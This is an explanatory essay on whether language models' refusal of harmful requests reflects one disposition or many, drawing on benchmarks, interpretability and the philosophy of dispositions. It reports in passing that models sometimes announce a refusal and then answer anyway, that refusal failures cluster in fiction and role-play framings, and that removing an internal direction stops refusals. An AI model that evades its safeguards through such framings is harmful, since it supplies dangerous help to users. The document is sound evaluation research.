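# Is refusing harmful requests one disposition or many?

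## What does it mean to say that a model refuses harmful requests?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn them into chat assistants, they train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon instructions, help with fraud, or abuse aimed at a real person. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it on a large set of harmful requests and publishes the share it refuses. If the share is high, people tend to say simply that the model refuses harmful requests.

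The statement that a model refuses harmful requests goes beyond a count of its refusals. It attributes a disposition to the model, meaning a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, which a model can have even when nobody is asking it for anything. It also suggests that there is only one such disposition. There may be several, each triggered by a different kind of request, and in that case a good score on one kind is weak evidence about the others.

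### How developers train refusal

A model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, rarely refuses requests. It learns to refuse in later training, called post-training. In the simplest version, developers collect harmful requests, write a suitable refusal for each and train the model to imitate them. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for national-security risks, lists the more elaborate methods now in common use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is then trained to give replies that the reward model scores highly. A variant replaces the human raters with an AI model. Deliberative alignment trains the assistant to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

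Developers base most of this on written policies. Anthropic post-trains its models to follow a document it calls a constitution, and it engages workers through data platforms to choose between replies and to attack the model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI publishes a long model specification. Such documents leave much open to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 scenarios in which legitimate values conflict, and tested twelve models from four companies on them. The behaviour of most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. They also gave three models OpenAI's specification and asked whether particular replies complied with it. The three agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is agreement by chance,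 1 is perfect agreement). These scenarios are dilemmas, so plainly harmful requests probably produce less disagreement. Still, nobody can infer a model's tendencies from the policy behind its training, because the policy only records what the developer wanted.

Developers also have to train models to answer harmless requests, because a model rewarded only for refusing will learn to refuse everything. For example, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards replies to harmless prompts with the average of a score from a reward model that favours helpful answers and a score from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the reply is a refusal. So developers want the model to follow a conditional: if the request is harmful, refuse, and otherwise answer. Philosophers call an account of a disposition single-track if one such conditional is enough to describe it, and multi-track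 if it takes several.

### How they test it

A refusal test needs a set of harmful prompts, the model's replies, and a judge, which is the person or program that labels each reply. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declined. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and its rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model declined. Harmless prompts test for over-refusal better when they look harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 items that pairs prompts that only sound dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous.

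Some testers fold the two rates into one number. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take audio input, does it this way, with TRR for the refusal rate on harmful requests and ORR for the over-refusal rate:

score = 2 × TRR × (1 − ORR) / (TRR + (1 − ORR))

A model that refuses everything scores 0, because its TRR and ORR are both 1. A model that refuses nothing also scores 0, because both rates are 0.

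The second rate is needed because a model can refuse often without being good at picking out what to refuse. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe replies to toxic prompts) in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found the two almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 11.70% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%. None of these is a current frontier model, and 21 is a small sample for a correlation, but the Airavata result alone is enough to show that this can happen.

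Tests use several kinds of judge to score replies, and the choice can affect the results. The crudest kind looks for stock phrases. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* release, for example, scores replies with a fixed refusal-phrase classifier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a set of 400 harmful requests and a classifier that labels each reply safe or unsafe. Many recent tests use another language model with written instructions. Scale Labs uses a panel of language models with a separate rubric for each prompt, because it considers keyword checks brittle. Language-model judges can be quite accurate, but they can disagree about harmful compliance, the measure of most interest. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, the figures for harmful compliance varied substantially, while those for over-refusal were stable.

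A refusal rate also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the product built around it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product puts in front of every conversation), the model gave harmless replies to 96.34% of harmful requests. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own website, the figure was 98.54%. Some services also add a filter outside the model that blocks a request before any reply appears, so not all the refusals a customer sees come from the model.

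### Words, withholding and tendency

"Refusal" can mean the words used to decline a request, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". It can also mean withholding harmful help, or the tendency to respond in these ways. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which seriously distorts measurements of refusal.

A model can say it refuses a harmful request and still answer it, or withhold the answer without saying it refuses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had to judge replies by what they delivered, because models sometimes declared a refusal and then supplied the answer anyway. A model may also reinterpret the request as a harmless one and answer that without saying so. In 77% of the 3,200 cases, the model returned a message that did not comply, and in about a tenth of those messages the reader had to infer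 the refusal because the reply never explicitly said no. A judge that looks for refusal phrases will miss some of these. The study used GPT-5.5 as its judge, with a codebook for human annotators, and it matched the human labels on whether the model complied in 95 of 100 test cases.

Developers increasingly want models to withhold harmful content without flatly refusing. Li and colleagues describe "safe completion" as an approach in which the model meets the user's underlying need and leaves out the harmful details, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section with that name. Whether a safe completion counts as a refusal depends on the judge's definition. In *HARC* (2026), a paper on safety training, the judge for harmless prompts counts a reply as a refusal if the model "declined, redirected, or gave a meta-reply". The GPT-5-mini judge in the over-refusal work counts direct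 refusals, such as "I'm not allowed to answer that question". A polite change of subject could therefore count as a refusal under the first definition and an answer under the second.

Whether partial refusals count as refusals can change a study's result. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then checked by making the request afresh. When partial refusals counted, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behavior correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8% and Llama barely changed, at 79.7%, which put Llama ahead. This happened because GPT-5.2 often declines one part of a request and offers something else, while Llama mostly either refuses fully or complies.

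Anthropic's reports blur the difference between withholding harmful help and declining a request. Their main figure, the harmless response rate, is the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm, so it measures withholding. When it rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* concluded that the newer model "more reliably refuses" harmful requests. That may be true, but the rate doesn't establish it, because a vague reply that helps nobody also counts as harmless without being a refusal. For harmless prompts, Anthropic instead measures the share with which the model "declined to engage". Opus 5's harmless response rate of 96.34% and its over-refusal rate of 0.09% therefore measure different behaviors.

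Nobody directly observes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testers see a request, which is the trigger (the condition that sets a disposition off), and a refusal, which is the manifestation (what the disposition produces when triggered). A refusal rate measures how often the model refuses the requests on one particular list. To infer a tendency from that rate, testers have to decide which requests belong together.

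### One request, sorted three ways

One example of a mild request is how to open a door lock without the key. Locksmiths explain this as part of their work, but the answer could also help a burglar. The small test set below contains that request, some similar ones, and a few requests about getting into a phone.

| Request | Harm category | Surface form | Intent cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I open a door lock without the key? | Burglary | Question | None |
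| Write a scene in which a character opens a door lock without the key, showing each step. | Burglary | Fiction | None |
| I'm locked out of my own flat. How do I open the lock without the key? | Burglary | Question | Harmless |
| My neighbour is away until Sunday. How do I get through her lock before she's back? | Burglary | Question | Harmful |
| How do I read the messages on a phone without the passcode? | Privacy | Question | None |
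| Write a scene in which a character reads the messages on a phone without the passcode, showing each step. | Privacy | Fiction | None |
| How do I read my sister's messages without her finding out? | Privacy | Question | Harmful |

Harm category is the subject matter of the possible harm. Surface form is how the person presents the request (its grammar, language, format and surrounding text), rather than what the request is for. An intent cue is anything in the text that bears on how the requester means to use the answer. Each column groups the same seven requests differently.

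Suppose a model refuses the request about the neighbour's lock and the one about the sister's messages, and answers the other five. If we sort the requests by harm category, the model refused one of four about burglary and one of three about privacy, which looks like a weak tendency to refuse that is about the same for both subjects. If we sort them by surface form, it refused two of five questions and neither request for fiction, so perhaps it is less likely to refuse when asked for a story. If we sort them by intent cue, it refused both requests with a harmful cue and none of the others. Each way of sorting the same seven results suggests a different tendency.

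A trigger class is a set of requests that testers group by harm category, surface form or intent and test as one kind. Test sets usually combine these groupings. Anthropic's harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, so they vary harm category and one aspect of surface form. Gondil's 300 requests cover ten topics at five levels of harm, with two paraphrases each. The number of classes is partly the tester's choice. Li and colleagues sorted requests into 14 harm categories, compared with Gondil's ten topics. An average across classes can hide large differences between them. In the study by Li and colleagues, models withheld the answer for 95% of requests about violent crime and 47% of requests for specialised advice.

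A breakdown by category can also hide a pattern in the form or intent of requests. Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Opus 5's failures in several subject areas clustered in requests for a mock-up, a piece of fiction or a role-play. A table of scores by policy area would spread those failures over many rows, none of which would look alarming.

### What researchers can see inside a model

A model's internal computations also provide evidence about refusal. As the model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information to later layers. One can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find a direction in that space by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. *HARC* uses one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, which allows for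 the possibility that a model might represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

A probe is a small, usually very simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, and seeing how the behaviour changes. In two dimensions, for example, if the activation is (3, 1) and the direction is (1, 0), then adding the direction twice gives (5, 1) and removing it gives (0, 1). If the model stops refusing after the removal, the direction played some part in refusing, at least on the requests in that experiment.

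### From some requests to all of them

No developer can test every harmful request, so every general statement about refusal rests on a selection. The *Artificial Analysis Safety Index*, a composite score from a company that benchmarks AI models, is unusually explicit about its selection. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This is a sensible place to start, but a buyer who concludes from a high score that a model refuses harmful requests in general is assuming that it also does so in the omitted areas, where refusing is hardest to get right.

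In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi asked whether a model that passed all of Anthropic's formal tests for a property would therefore have that property, and argued that if not, the tests needed to be better. For refusal, the answer depends on whether requests outside the test trigger the same tendency as those inside it (how much evidence a pass provides is a separate, statistical question). From the seven results on the lock and phone requests, a developer might announce that the model refuses anyone who reveals a bad purpose. This implies that the model would refuse someone who mentions the neighbour's absence and then asks for the method as a short story. But none of the seven requests combines a bad purpose with fiction, and the model has so far written every story it was asked for.

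## What makes a disposition one or many?

A model may refuse to explain how to open a neighbour's lock. Whether it would also refuse to describe the method in a short story depends on whether one disposition governs both responses. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to count dispositions. Their examples are mostly vases and magnets, but their arguments apply to refusal with little change.

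### One trigger, one manifestation

On the standard view, a disposition's trigger and manifestation together make it the disposition it is, and a conditional links the two. To say that a glass is disposed to break when hit is to say that it would break if something hit it. The conditional is counterfactual, so it can be true of a glass that nothing ever hits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed it.

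On this view, a different trigger or a different manifestation makes a different disposition. This rule is hard to apply to everyday words for dispositions, because they rarely name the trigger. "Fragile" doesn't mention hitting, for example, and fragile things also break when people drop or twist them. The encyclopedia distinguishes such conventional dispositions from canonical ones, which specify both the trigger and the manifestation, like the disposition to break when hit. "Refuses harmful requests" works more like "fragile" in practice. It names a trigger and a manifestation, as a canonical disposition does, but "harmful request" covers nerve agents, forged invoices and abuse of a classmate.

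The encyclopedia also warns against concluding that a disposition is multi-track just because the word for it changes meaning with context. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, but a vet may use it to mean poisonous to dogs, which is a different disposition. Similarly, a school and a computer security firm may mean different things by "harmful". If a model suits one of them and disappoints the other, they may have asked about different dispositions. They have to agree on a list of harmful requests before they can ask whether the model has one tendency to refuse everything on it.

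### Why one conditional is rarely enough

Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that hardly any ordinary disposition is single-track. In her view, a conditional can describe a disposition on its own only if it meets two requirements. It must be true of everything that has the disposition, leaving aside outside interference, and the disposition must manifest only in response to the trigger that the conditional names.

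Suppose the conditional for fragility has only one trigger, as in "if a hammer hit it, it would break." This is probably true of every fragile thing, but a glass can also break when someone drops it, and an old wooden chair can split when someone moves it to a room at a different temperature. Under this conditional, those breakings would not count as manifestations of fragility, though they plainly are. Vetter later made a similar argument in a book. Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Potentiality Chapter 2 (Vetter)*, a summary of that chapter, describes the problem differently, saying that picking one trigger leaves out objects that people think of as disposed in some other way. Both versions apply to refusal. "If the request is about nerve agents, the model refuses" leaves out the model's refusals about fraud, as well as any model that refuses only fraud.

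Making the trigger more general doesn't solve the problem. Vetter tries the conditional "if it were stressed, it would break", where an object is stressed if anything on the list of possible triggers happens to it. A change of temperature is on the list because it can split a chair, so a vase carried into a warmer room counts as stressed. The vase doesn't break, so the conditional is false of it, even though it is fragile and nothing protected it. The conditional fails because the vase met a trigger that works on other fragile things.

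The usual logic of counterfactuals explains why generalising fails. "If A happened, C would happen" is true when C happens in all the possible situations with A that differ least from the actual one. "If something hit the vase, it would break" therefore does not imply "if something hit the vase or warmed it, it would break", because the vase may be warmed, not hit, in the situation that differs least. Vetter points out that this may well be the case, since people who know that a vase breaks easily take care not to hit it.

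The claim "If the request is harmful, the model refuses" is also false if the model answers a single harmful request of any kind, even if it refuses nearly all others. A developer can weaken the claim to say that the model usually refuses, but then its truth depends on the mix of requests.

Vetter argues that the problem remains when there is only one kind of trigger, if that trigger comes in degrees. For the disposition to break when struck, she imagines a conversation in which a vase counts as fragile if the minimum force needed to break it is between 0.1 and 10 newtons. A vase called Ming breaks at 5 newtons or more, a more delicate one called Meissen breaks at 1 newton, and one called Amphora is slightly tougher than Ming. All three count as fragile, so the conditional has to fit all of them.

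| Minimum blow named in the conditional | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1 newtons | It is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2 newtons. |
| 5 newtons | It is false of Amphora, and it does not count Meissen's breaking at 2 newtons as a manifestation. |
| 10 newtons | It is true of all three, but it does not count Ming's breaking at 8 newtons as a manifestation. |

Specifying a maximum force for the blow, or a range of forces, fails for the same reasons. Vetter concludes that even this narrow disposition needs infinitely many conditionals, one for each exact force. Only a contrived disposition, such as the disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons, might be single-track.

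Harm also comes in degrees, and Gondil's requests had five levels of it. If one model refuses from level 2 upwards and another only from level 4, people might well describe both as refusing harmful requests. But "refuses at level 2 and above" is false of the laxer model, and "refuses at level 4 and above" leaves out the stricter model's refusals at levels 2 and 3.

If Vetter is right, then, refusal is almost certainly multi-track, but so are fragility and solubility, and the label says little about refusal in particular. Philosophers also disagree about what follows from it. She reads Brian Ellis as holding that only the very specific dispositions are real, which would make "fragile" an umbrella term for a bunch of them. Alexander Bird, on her reading, accepts fragility as a disposition but treats the specific ones as more basic. Her reply to both is that physics doesn't work this way. An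 electric charge pushes or pulls another charge with a different force at every distance, and one law covers all the cases:

F = ε × Q × q / r²

Here Q and q are the two charges, r is the distance between them and ε is a constant. Nobody thinks of charge as infinitely many separate dispositions, because a single formula generates all the conditionals.

The example suggests a reasonable standard for refusal. There would be strong grounds for calling refusal one disposition if a single curve relating a request's harmfulness to the chance of refusal fitted requests about weapons, fraud and harassment. If each subject needed its own curve, there would be good reason to suspect several dispositions.

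### Leaving out the trigger

Vetter's own solution is to define a disposition only by what it is a disposition to do, and not by its triggers. On her account, fragility is defined by breaking alone, and a thing is fragile if it can easily break. She draws on the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines "fragile" and "soluble" by what can happen to a thing, without mentioning triggers. The variety of triggers is then no longer a problem, because "it can break" only requires the vase to break in some of the relevant situations, whereas "if it were stressed, it would break" requires it to break in all the nearest ones. Her account also allows for degrees, since some things break more easily than others.

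One way to measure "easily" is to hold a thing's internal features fixed, vary its surroundings and see in what proportion of situations it breaks. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts only the situations in which the trigger occurs. A refusal rate on harmful requests is much like their measure, but uses a finite list of prompts instead of all possible situations. Their proposal also has the familiar difficulty that nobody has a good way to decide how much weight to give each situation.

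Proportions can also mislead when the things compared exist in different sets of situations. Wildman, in *Potential problems?*, imagines a natural king cobra that kills half the people it bites and a part-machine cobra that kills 45 per cent. The natural cobra is more venomous to humans. But humans designed the part-machine cobra's machinery, so it exists only in situations where there are people to bite, while the natural cobra also exists in many where there are none. Suppose there are 1,000 situations for each snake, that people are present in 200 of the natural cobra's, and that each snake bites someone whenever it can. The natural cobra kills in 100 situations and the part-machine cobra in 450, so the proportions rank the less venomous snake as more venomous. Comparing two assistants by the share of all their conversations that end in refusal can mislead in the same way, because one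 may get more harmful requests. Vetter can reply that degrees are basic and need no definition in terms of proportions, but Wildman thinks this leaves them mysterious.

Leaving out the trigger causes a more serious problem for refusal. If the manifestation is all that matters, a model that refuses everything has the same disposition as a well-trained model, only to a higher degree, because it can refuse very easily. But developers are trying to produce a model that tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and nobody can describe that ability without mentioning what the model responds to.

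Wildman discusses a similar case, in which a fear of clowns and a fear of dogs both manifest as fear yet seem to be two dispositions. Vetter answers that the manifestations are more specific than fear: one is being afraid of clowns, and the other is being afraid of dogs. She could likewise say that refusing a harmful request is a different manifestation from refusing a harmless one. But then refusing a request about weapons also differs from refusing one about fraud, and her account gives no rule for how finely to divide manifestations. The trigger is now part of the manifestation, and the problem of counting dispositions remains. *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions* (2020) makes the related objection that Vetter gives up an advantage of her account by treating some manifestations as conditional.

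### When two tracks belong together

Sungho Choi, in *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025), objects that Vetter never addresses when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of one disposition. He calls the consequences for her discussion "devastating". Whether or not he is right about that, the question matters for refusal, because people can agree that a model refuses requests about weapons and requests about fraud and still disagree about whether it has one disposition or two.

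A common manifestation is neither necessary nor sufficient for two tracks to belong to the same disposition. The fear of clowns and the fear of dogs have the same manifestation but seem to be separate dispositions. A single disposition can also have tracks with different manifestations. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* gives the example of mass, taken from the philosopher D. H. Mellor. An object's mass disposes it to accelerate by a certain amount when a force acts on it, and also to exert a force on other masses. With refusal, testers also disagree about what the manifestation is.

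A better answer appeals to the causal basis, the property of a thing that, together with the trigger, brings about the manifestation. In a fragile glass, this is something about its molecular structure. On this view, two tracks belong to one disposition if they have the same basis. In *The Identity of Dispositions*, Barton, Grenier and colleagues explain why a shared basis is not enough. Exactly the same qualities of a glass could account for both its fragility and its electrical resistance, but a disposition to break is different from a disposition to block a current. They therefore propose that two single-track dispositions are the same only if they share a basis and whatever triggers a particular manifestation of one triggers the same manifestation of the other.

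This rule determines when two descriptions refer to the same single-track disposition, but multi-track dispositions need a looser rule. A magnet's powers to attract and to repel are two dispositions by the first rule, and Barton and colleagues treat them as parts of a larger one, magnetism. They say two such complex dispositions are identical if they have the same parts. That doesn't settle which parts belong together, so Choi's question is still open.

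Their examples also show that behaviour can be misleading about a disposition's basis. In one, a domino falls onto two others, either of which would be enough to knock over the last one. Someone who could see only the first and last dominoes would assume there was one chain. Similarly, a language model could have two mechanisms, either of which would be enough to make it refuse the same request. A researcher who switched one of them off would see no change in the reply, but would be wrong to conclude that the mechanism had played no part.

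Things that share a disposition can also have different bases for it. Some objects are fragile because their atoms are irregularly arranged, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. For this reason many philosophers think that a disposition is not identical with its basis. Two models could likewise have the same disposition to refuse but compute their refusals differently. Requiring a common basis makes most sense for the tracks within one model. Even there, whether the tracks share a basis depends on how much of the model a researcher includes in it, because the whole network is trivially the basis of everything the model does.

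A third proposal is that tracks belong together when they covary, meaning that one tends to be strong where the other is strong and to change when the other changes. But separate dispositions can covary too. Metals that conduct electricity well also tend to conduct heat well, because the same free electrons carry both, yet electrical and thermal conductivity are still two dispositions. Covariation can also arise without a common basis. A careful company probably trains its models to refuse harmful requests about both weapons and fraud, while a careless one neglects both. The two refusal rates would then rise and fall together across companies, even if every model handled the two subjects with completely separate mechanisms.

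Experiments on one model largely avoid this problem. If researchers train a model only on refusing fraud requests and it also refuses more requests about weapons, the company's general diligence can't be the reason.

None of these proposals works as a definition, and a tester doesn't really need one. Testers want one result to predict another, so they should care most about covariation, particularly under deliberate change. Evidence of a common basis helps because such a basis would explain the covariation and give some reason to expect it to continue with new requests. The weakest evidence is that two replies use the same words, such as "I can't help with that."

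### Why one answered request proves little

The simple conditional analysis has another well-known problem, unrelated to the number of tracks. A thing can have a disposition but fail to manifest it when the trigger occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fragile glass in protective packing, which wouldn't break if something hit it but is still fragile. The packing is a mask, which blocks the manifestation but leaves the disposition in place. A fink removes the disposition just before it would manifest. The standard example is a device that makes a live electrical wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it.

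There are also mimics, which produce the manifestation without the disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish within earshot of someone who hates styrofoam. If anything struck the dish, he would hear it and tear the dish apart, so the dish would break when struck even though it isn't fragile.

Masks, finks and mimics all have counterparts in refusal. The text around a request may act as a mask if it stops a model from refusing something it would otherwise refuse. A service that swapped in a version without refusal training whenever someone mentioned explosives would be a fink. A filter outside the model that blocks requests is a mimic. A single answered or blocked request therefore doesn't prove whether the model has the disposition. Responses also vary by chance, so a model that refuses a certain request nine times out of ten will refuse it five times in a row only 59% of the time.

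A developer could explain away every failure to refuse as the effect of a mask. Philosophers face a similar problem when they try to repair the conditional by adding "other things being equal", as many do. Critics reply that this may amount to saying that the glass would break unless it didn't. A claim about a mask therefore needs independent support. At a minimum, the refusal should return when someone removes the suspected mask, and the same mask should have a similar effect on other requests.

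Even then, two accounts can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to explain the neighbour's lock when asked directly, but explains it in a story. The model may have a general disposition to refuse such requests, which fiction masks, or its disposition may only ever have covered direct questions. Lewis preferred the equivalent of the second account for the packed glass, which he described as disposed to break when struck without the packing. He thought the choice was about how people specify triggers and didn't reveal anything deep about dispositions.

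The choice matters to developers. If fiction is a mask, the model still has what it needs to refuse, and the developer has to stop fiction from interfering. If fiction was never a trigger, the model has to learn to refuse in stories. Evidence from inside the model could help tell the two cases apart. If the model internally represents the story request as harmful and would refuse it if some other process didn't intervene, the disposition appears to be masked. If there is no sign of such a representation, a missing track is more likely.

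Interference from within a thing is harder to classify. Kittle discusses an example from Randolph Clarke, in which a strong man acquires an internal property that saps his strength. Choi denies that a thing can have both a disposition and an internal fink for it, and Clarke and others disagree. Refusal raises a similar difficulty, because a model trained to refuse is also trained to be helpful. If its helpfulness leads it to comply with some class of requests, one could say that it is disposed to refuse them but that something else in it prevents the refusal. But whatever prevents the refusal is part of the model, and a disposition that the model itself always blocks is of little use to someone who wants to know what the model will do.

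### Three accounts of refusal

These distinctions give three accounts of a model that refuses requests about weapons, fraud and harassment. In practice they shade into one another.

On the single-track account, the model responds to only one feature of a request, its harmfulness, and refuses when the request is harmful enough. Strictly speaking, Vetter's argument about degrees rules this account out, but a single curve relating harmfulness to the chance of refusal preserves its main idea that refusal depends on harmfulness alone.

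A model could instead have one disposition with several tracks. It would recognise dangerous chemistry and forged invoices by different signs, and some tracks might be stronger than others, but all of them would contribute to a common assessment of harm, which would lead to the refusal.

The model could instead have several dispositions that have little in common except that each leads to a refusal. In that case, training would have taught it separate responses to requests involving weapons, fraud and harassment.

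| | One single-track disposition | One disposition, several tracks | Several dispositions, common output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation across models | High between all trigger classes | Positive between all classes, but higher between some than others | Low, unless developers train the classes together |
| Spread of change | Training on one class changes the others about equally | Training on one class partly changes the others | Change mostly stays within the class |
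| Internal mechanism | One representation of harm leads to refusal in every class | Several ways of detecting harm feed a common assessment | Separate routes, perhaps with a shared last step |
| Generalisation of tests | A pass on one class supports a claim about the rest | A pass supports a weaker claim, and each track needs some testing | Each class needs its own test |

One disposition with several tracks and several dispositions with a common output are the hardest cases to tell apart. Suppose a burglar alarm has a sensor on the door, another on the window and a single bell. Cutting the wire to the bell silences the alarm whichever sensor is triggered, but it doesn't show whether the sensors have anything else in common. Similarly, a researcher might find one internal direction whose removal stops a model from refusing anything. That direction could carry a common assessment of harm,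 or it could be only a common output, like the bell. A more informative test would be to make the model better at detecting one kind of harm and check whether it also gets better at detecting others.

The answer may also depend on how testers divide triggers into classes. A model might treat all harm categories alike but respond quite differently to requests phrased as questions and requests phrased as stories. It would then have one disposition by harm category and several by surface form. The question is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which classes are at issue.

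A refusal rate alone also cannot decide between the accounts, since all of them are compatible with a model that refuses 98% of a test set. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) draws a similar distinction using Aristotle's concept of *hexis*, a stable organisation of dispositions. The article is mainly about emotion, but it argues that establishing alignment requires both replies an evaluator approves of and evidence that the underlying dispositions stay stable when inputs and incentives change. For refusal, this means looking at how the refusal rate changes when someone alters the model or its prompts.

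### Is honesty one trait?

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, apparently without being caught. In some tests, the children marked their own work after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. In others, they could take coins left within reach or report their own results in athletic contests. If honesty were a single trait of the simplest kind, a child who was honest in one test should have been honest in the others. But the correlation between one kind of test and another was typically only about 0.2, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was largely a set of habits specific to particular situations.

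A correlation of 0.2 is too small to justify trusting a child with money because they didn't cheat on a test. Suppose half the children in a group cheat on a school test and half take money from a box. If the two were unrelated, 50% of the children who didn't cheat would also leave the money alone. With a correlation of 0.2, 60% would.

Defenders of a general trait had a good reply, which was that one test is a poor measure of anybody. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed some of the data and found a modest general tendency running through the tests, although he too rejected the idea that children are simply honest or dishonest. Seymour Epstein and others later stressed how much clearer people's consistency becomes when researchers average over many occasions. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the correlation between the average of k tests and the average of k other tests is:

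k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2 and ten tests in each set, this comes to 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. The weak correlations that seemed to refute the trait are therefore enough to rank children quite reliably by overall honesty.

Averaging helps much less to predict behavior in a single new situation. On the same assumptions, the average of ten tests correlates at only about 0.38 with one further test, and no number of tests can raise this above the square root of r, about 0.45. So both sides were partly right. Children do differ in overall honesty, but a child's overall honesty only weakly predicts how he or she will respond to a particular temptation.

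Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that much of what is stable about a person is a profile of "if-then" patterns. A child might lash out whenever other children tease him and stay calm whenever an adult tells him off. Another child might do the opposite and be just as aggressive on average, so the average would hide the difference between them, even though each is quite predictable. These profiles are in effect lists of conditionals, as on a multi-track account, and Choi's question applies to them too, because listing the conditionals doesn't settle whether they are tracks of one disposition.

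The dispute over honesty lasted for decades partly because the evidence was mostly correlations between people. Hartshorne and May could not compare two copies of the same child, one of them taught not to take money, to see whether the teaching also reduced cheating on exams. Researchers can make this kind of comparison with a language model if they have access to its weights.

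## Does a model that refuses one category of harm refuse the others?

For language models, the closest thing to Hartshorne and May's records is a table with a row for each model, a column for each harmful request and a mark wherever the model refused. Most readers of such a table look first at the average refusal rate for each category. These rates can differ widely; Li and colleagues found 95% for violent crime and 47% for specialised advice.

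The averages could come from a single disposition to refuse, or from a strong disposition to refuse requests about violence and a separate, weaker one to refuse requests for advice. A single disposition would produce the same figures if nearly all models refused requests about violence and only the strictest refused requests for advice.

### One trait, unequal difficulty

Exam designers face the same problem. If pupils do well in arithmetic and badly in geometry, the geometry questions may simply have been harder. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this, gives each person a trait level and each question, or item, a difficulty. Applied to refusal, its standard formula is:

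P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, and b is the difficulty of the request, which is high when only models with a strong tendency are likely to refuse it. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of refusal rises as θ increases.

Suppose a strict model has θ = 2, a lenient one has θ = 0, and both of the following requests have a = 1.

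| | Easy request (b = −1) | Hard request (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model (θ = 2) | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Lenient model (θ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

If the easy request is about violence and the hard one asks for advice, the lenient model refuses the violence request 73% of the time and the advice request 27% of the time. A single number, θ, describes its tendency to refuse, but someone who saw only those two rates might conclude that it has two dispositions.

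A single trait can't produce a crossover, though, because as long as a is positive, the model with the higher θ is more likely to refuse each request, whatever its difficulty. So if one model refuses more weapons requests than another but fewer fraud requests, and chance can't explain it, the two models differ in more than one trait.

Crossovers don't show up in averages over many models, and they show up reliably in single-model rates only when there are many prompts. Li and colleagues had only about 14 per category. With that number, the measured refusal rate of a model that actually refuses 70% of the time will typically be off by about 12 percentage points.

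### The audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety is a suite of five benchmarks, hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, that reports one average score for each model. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for evidence that a single tendency to refuse underlies the scores. Four of the five benchmarks seemed suitable, but three of those were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, there is too little variation to tell whether models that pass one item also tend to pass another. That left only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67.

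The audit covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench requests, of which 199 are direct, 99 are contextual (set within a longer scenario), and 100 ask for copyrighted text. HarmBench also sorts the requests into seven subject domains, including cybercrime, harassment, and chemical or biological harm. Two language models judged each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave the top mark.

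They then hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and checked how well each version predicted the hidden ones, repeating this for five random splits. In the versions with several traits, a × (θ − b) becomes a sum of such terms, one per trait. Some of these versions let every request depend on every trait, while others assigned each request to one trait in advance, based on its type or subject.

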